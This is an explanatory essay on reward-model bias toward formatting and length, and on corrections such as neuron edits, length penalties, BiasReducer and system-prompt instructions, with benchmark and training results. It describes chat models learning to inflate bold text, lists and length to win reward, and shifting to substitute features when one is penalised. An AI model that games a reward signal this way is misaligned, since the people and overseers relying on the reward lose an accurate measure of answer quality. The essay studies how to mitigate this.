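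They tested six reward models on RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one. When the incorrect answer had the better formatting, the edit raised average accuracy by 7.3 points, to 53.5%. When the correct answer had the better formatting, the edit lowered accuracy by 5.1 points, to 83%. A reward model that ignored formatting would score the same in both cases. The edit narrowed the gap between them from about 42 points to 30.

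Some of the remaining gap may come from length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) corrected the reward model FsfairX for length alone. On the same benchmark, the model's accuracy rose from 50% to 80% when the incorrect answer had the better style, and fell from 88% to 60% when the correct answer did.

Shinoda and colleagues also trained chat models with their corrected reward models and counted the bold marks in the answers. Their method finds neurons whose activity rises or falls with any of five surface features, including length and bold text, and fixes those neurons at their median values. They compared it with two corrections for length, a penalty of 0.001 points per character and a regression that estimates how much of each score comes from length. They used each version of each reward model to label answers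 to about 60,000 prompts, then trained Gemma 2 9B on the results with DPO. The table summarises its answers to the questions in MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Each bold phrase has two marks, and the last column is calculated from the other two columns.

| Reward model | Correction | Characters per answer | Bold marks per answer | Bold marks per 1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | none | 1,323 | 14.8 | 11.2 |
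| GRM | none | 1,538 | 21.2 | 13.8 |
| GRM | length penalty | 1,194 | 18.3 | 15.3 |
| GRM | length regression | 1,446 | 20.0 | 13.8 |
| GRM | neuron edit | 1,511 | 20.1 | 13.3 |
| FsfairX | none | 1,612 | 18.6 | 11.6 |
| FsfairX | length penalty | 1,346 | 15.3 | 11.3 |
| FsfairX | length regression | 1,289 | 14.2 | 11.0 |
| FsfairX | neuron edit | 1,611 | 18.4 | 11.4 |

The neuron edit barely reduced bold text, even though bold text was one of its targets, probably because GRM's preference for bold text hardly changed. When two answers differed in bold text, GRM preferred the one with more of it 65.3% of the time before the edit and 65.0% after it.

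The length corrections further reduced the number of bold marks, mostly by making answers shorter. Under GRM, the length penalty actually increased the density of bold text.

With GRM, the length penalty lowered Gemma's win rate on AlpacaEval from 57.2% to 50.0%, but raised its length-adjusted win rate from 58.8% to 61.5%. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, tends to rate formatted answers higher, so the lower unadjusted win rate is weak evidence that the answers became worse.

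*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits only the reward model's final layer. It learns a separate correction for each of several attributes, including length, formatting and emoji, then applies only the corrections that most affect the scores on a new dataset.

They then trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning. Its average answer grew from 274 words to 331 with the original reward model, but only to 285 with the edited one. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the answers from training with the edited reward model slightly higher for quality. These results cover length, verbosity and flattery, so they do not show whether headers or emoji also became less common.

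### Restraining the chat model during training

A stronger KL penalty limits how much formatting can increase, as runs by Wang, Zhang and colleagues showed, but it also restrains every other change, including improvements. Zhang and colleagues similarly criticize a form of DPO that uses pessimistic reward estimates, saying it slows both the growth of formatting and the gains in performance.

A direct penalty is more selective. The developer counts a feature in each answer and subtracts an amount from the reward, as the length penalty does for characters. The right amount is hard to choose. Suppose a model uses lists in 27% of its answers, a list adds 0.1 points of reward, and $\beta$ is 0.05. According to the log-odds rule, ideal training would raise the share of answers with lists to 73%. Subtracting 0.1 points from every answer with a list would keep the share at 27%, but subtracting 0.2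 would cut it to 5%. The developer would also have to adjust the amount during training, because the reward gap depends on the answers that the model currently writes.

Penalizing one feature can also encourage a substitute, such as lines of bold text in place of headers marked with number signs. Something similar may have happened with the length penalty under GRM, where exclamation marks rose from 0.50 to 0.66 per answer, though a difference this small could be due to chance.

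Preference data that favors plain text for some prompts and formatting for others could teach the model when to format. For a condolence note, the preferred answer would be plain and the rejected one bulleted, while for instructions on setting up a router, numbered steps would be preferred to a dense paragraph. This variety might also prevent the problem that Wang, Shi and colleagues described, in which one format spreads to every prompt.

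Their own remedy is to add an output that predicts the average reward for each prompt, and to subtract that prediction from the score. The prediction depends only on the prompt, so subtracting it cannot change the order of two answers to the same prompt. In their example, where an advertisement overtook a technology article, the improvement must therefore have come from how the extra output changed the reward model's training.

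### Rules, settings and instructions

Companies also write down how their models should format answers. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of intended behaviour, has a section called "Use appropriate style". In September 2025, OpenAI expanded the principles and examples for the default personality. It also ranked users' instructions above the document's guidelines, so users can override formatting defaults that are set as guidelines. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, and some of them have included instructions to avoid lists in casual conversation.

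A written rule has no effect until the company trains the model to follow it or puts it in the system prompt. A system prompt is quicker to change than a model's weights, but it covers only the product that uses it, so developers who use the same model through the API must write their own. ChatGPT users can also adjust emoji use in the app's settings.

Plain instructions to avoid formatting can work very well. When Freeburg asked for essays in prose without markdown, eleven of the twelve models used no formatting, including two that had used none before.

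This suggests that these models use markdown by default when the prompt doesn't specify a format. A chat model's probabilities depend on the whole prompt, so training can make bullets likely after an ordinary question without making them likely after a request for prose. A developer who wants less formatting may therefore not need to retrain the model.

Em dashes were harder to suppress. Under the same instruction, GPT-4.1's rate fell only from 10.62 to 9.10 per 1,000 words. That instruction did not mention em dashes, so Freeburg ran another test that banned them by name. GPT-4.1 still used 3.86 per 1,000 words, and 6.97 in essays of about 5,000 words. Claude Opus 4.6 used none in either case. The same feature can therefore be a habit in one model and only a default in another.

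The markdown result is limited because all the prompts asked for essays, which suit prose, and the instruction named every feature that Freeburg counted. A request for a recipe, or the twentieth message of a conversation, would be a harder test. A total ban is also easier to follow than "use a list only when it helps", which requires judgement about each answer. Most people never write such an instruction, so the default formatting still determines most of what they see.

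### Removing too much

Some answers need structure. A table makes it easier to compare five phones on six features, and numbered steps help a person assembling furniture keep their place. A correction that stops formatting from affecting a reward model's scores removes a preference that people largely share, at least for well-structured answers.

Editing a reward model can even reverse its preference for formatting. Sun and colleagues took the markdown features they had found in the Skywork reward model and switched them off in Tülu 3's reward model. Accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% when the incorrect answer had the better formatting, but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% when the correct answer did. The edited model therefore tended to favour plainer answers. Its accuracy also fell from 73.8% to 63.4% when both answers had the same formatting, so the edit had damaged its judgement of content.

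A 50% win rate in a stripping test does not rule out either problem. A reward model could reach 50% by ignoring lists altogether, or by favouring them in recipes and disfavouring them in condolence notes. The second behaviour would be far more useful, but both can produce the same average over all prompts.

Applying the same penalty to every prompt can also remove the most useful lists. Suppose a model uses lists in 80% of its answers to how-to questions and 20% of its casual replies. If the penalty lowers the log-odds of using a list by 2 on every prompt, lists fall to 35% of how-to answers and 3% of casual replies. That is a drop of 45 percentage points for how-to answers and only 17 for casual replies, even though lists were least welcome in the casual replies.
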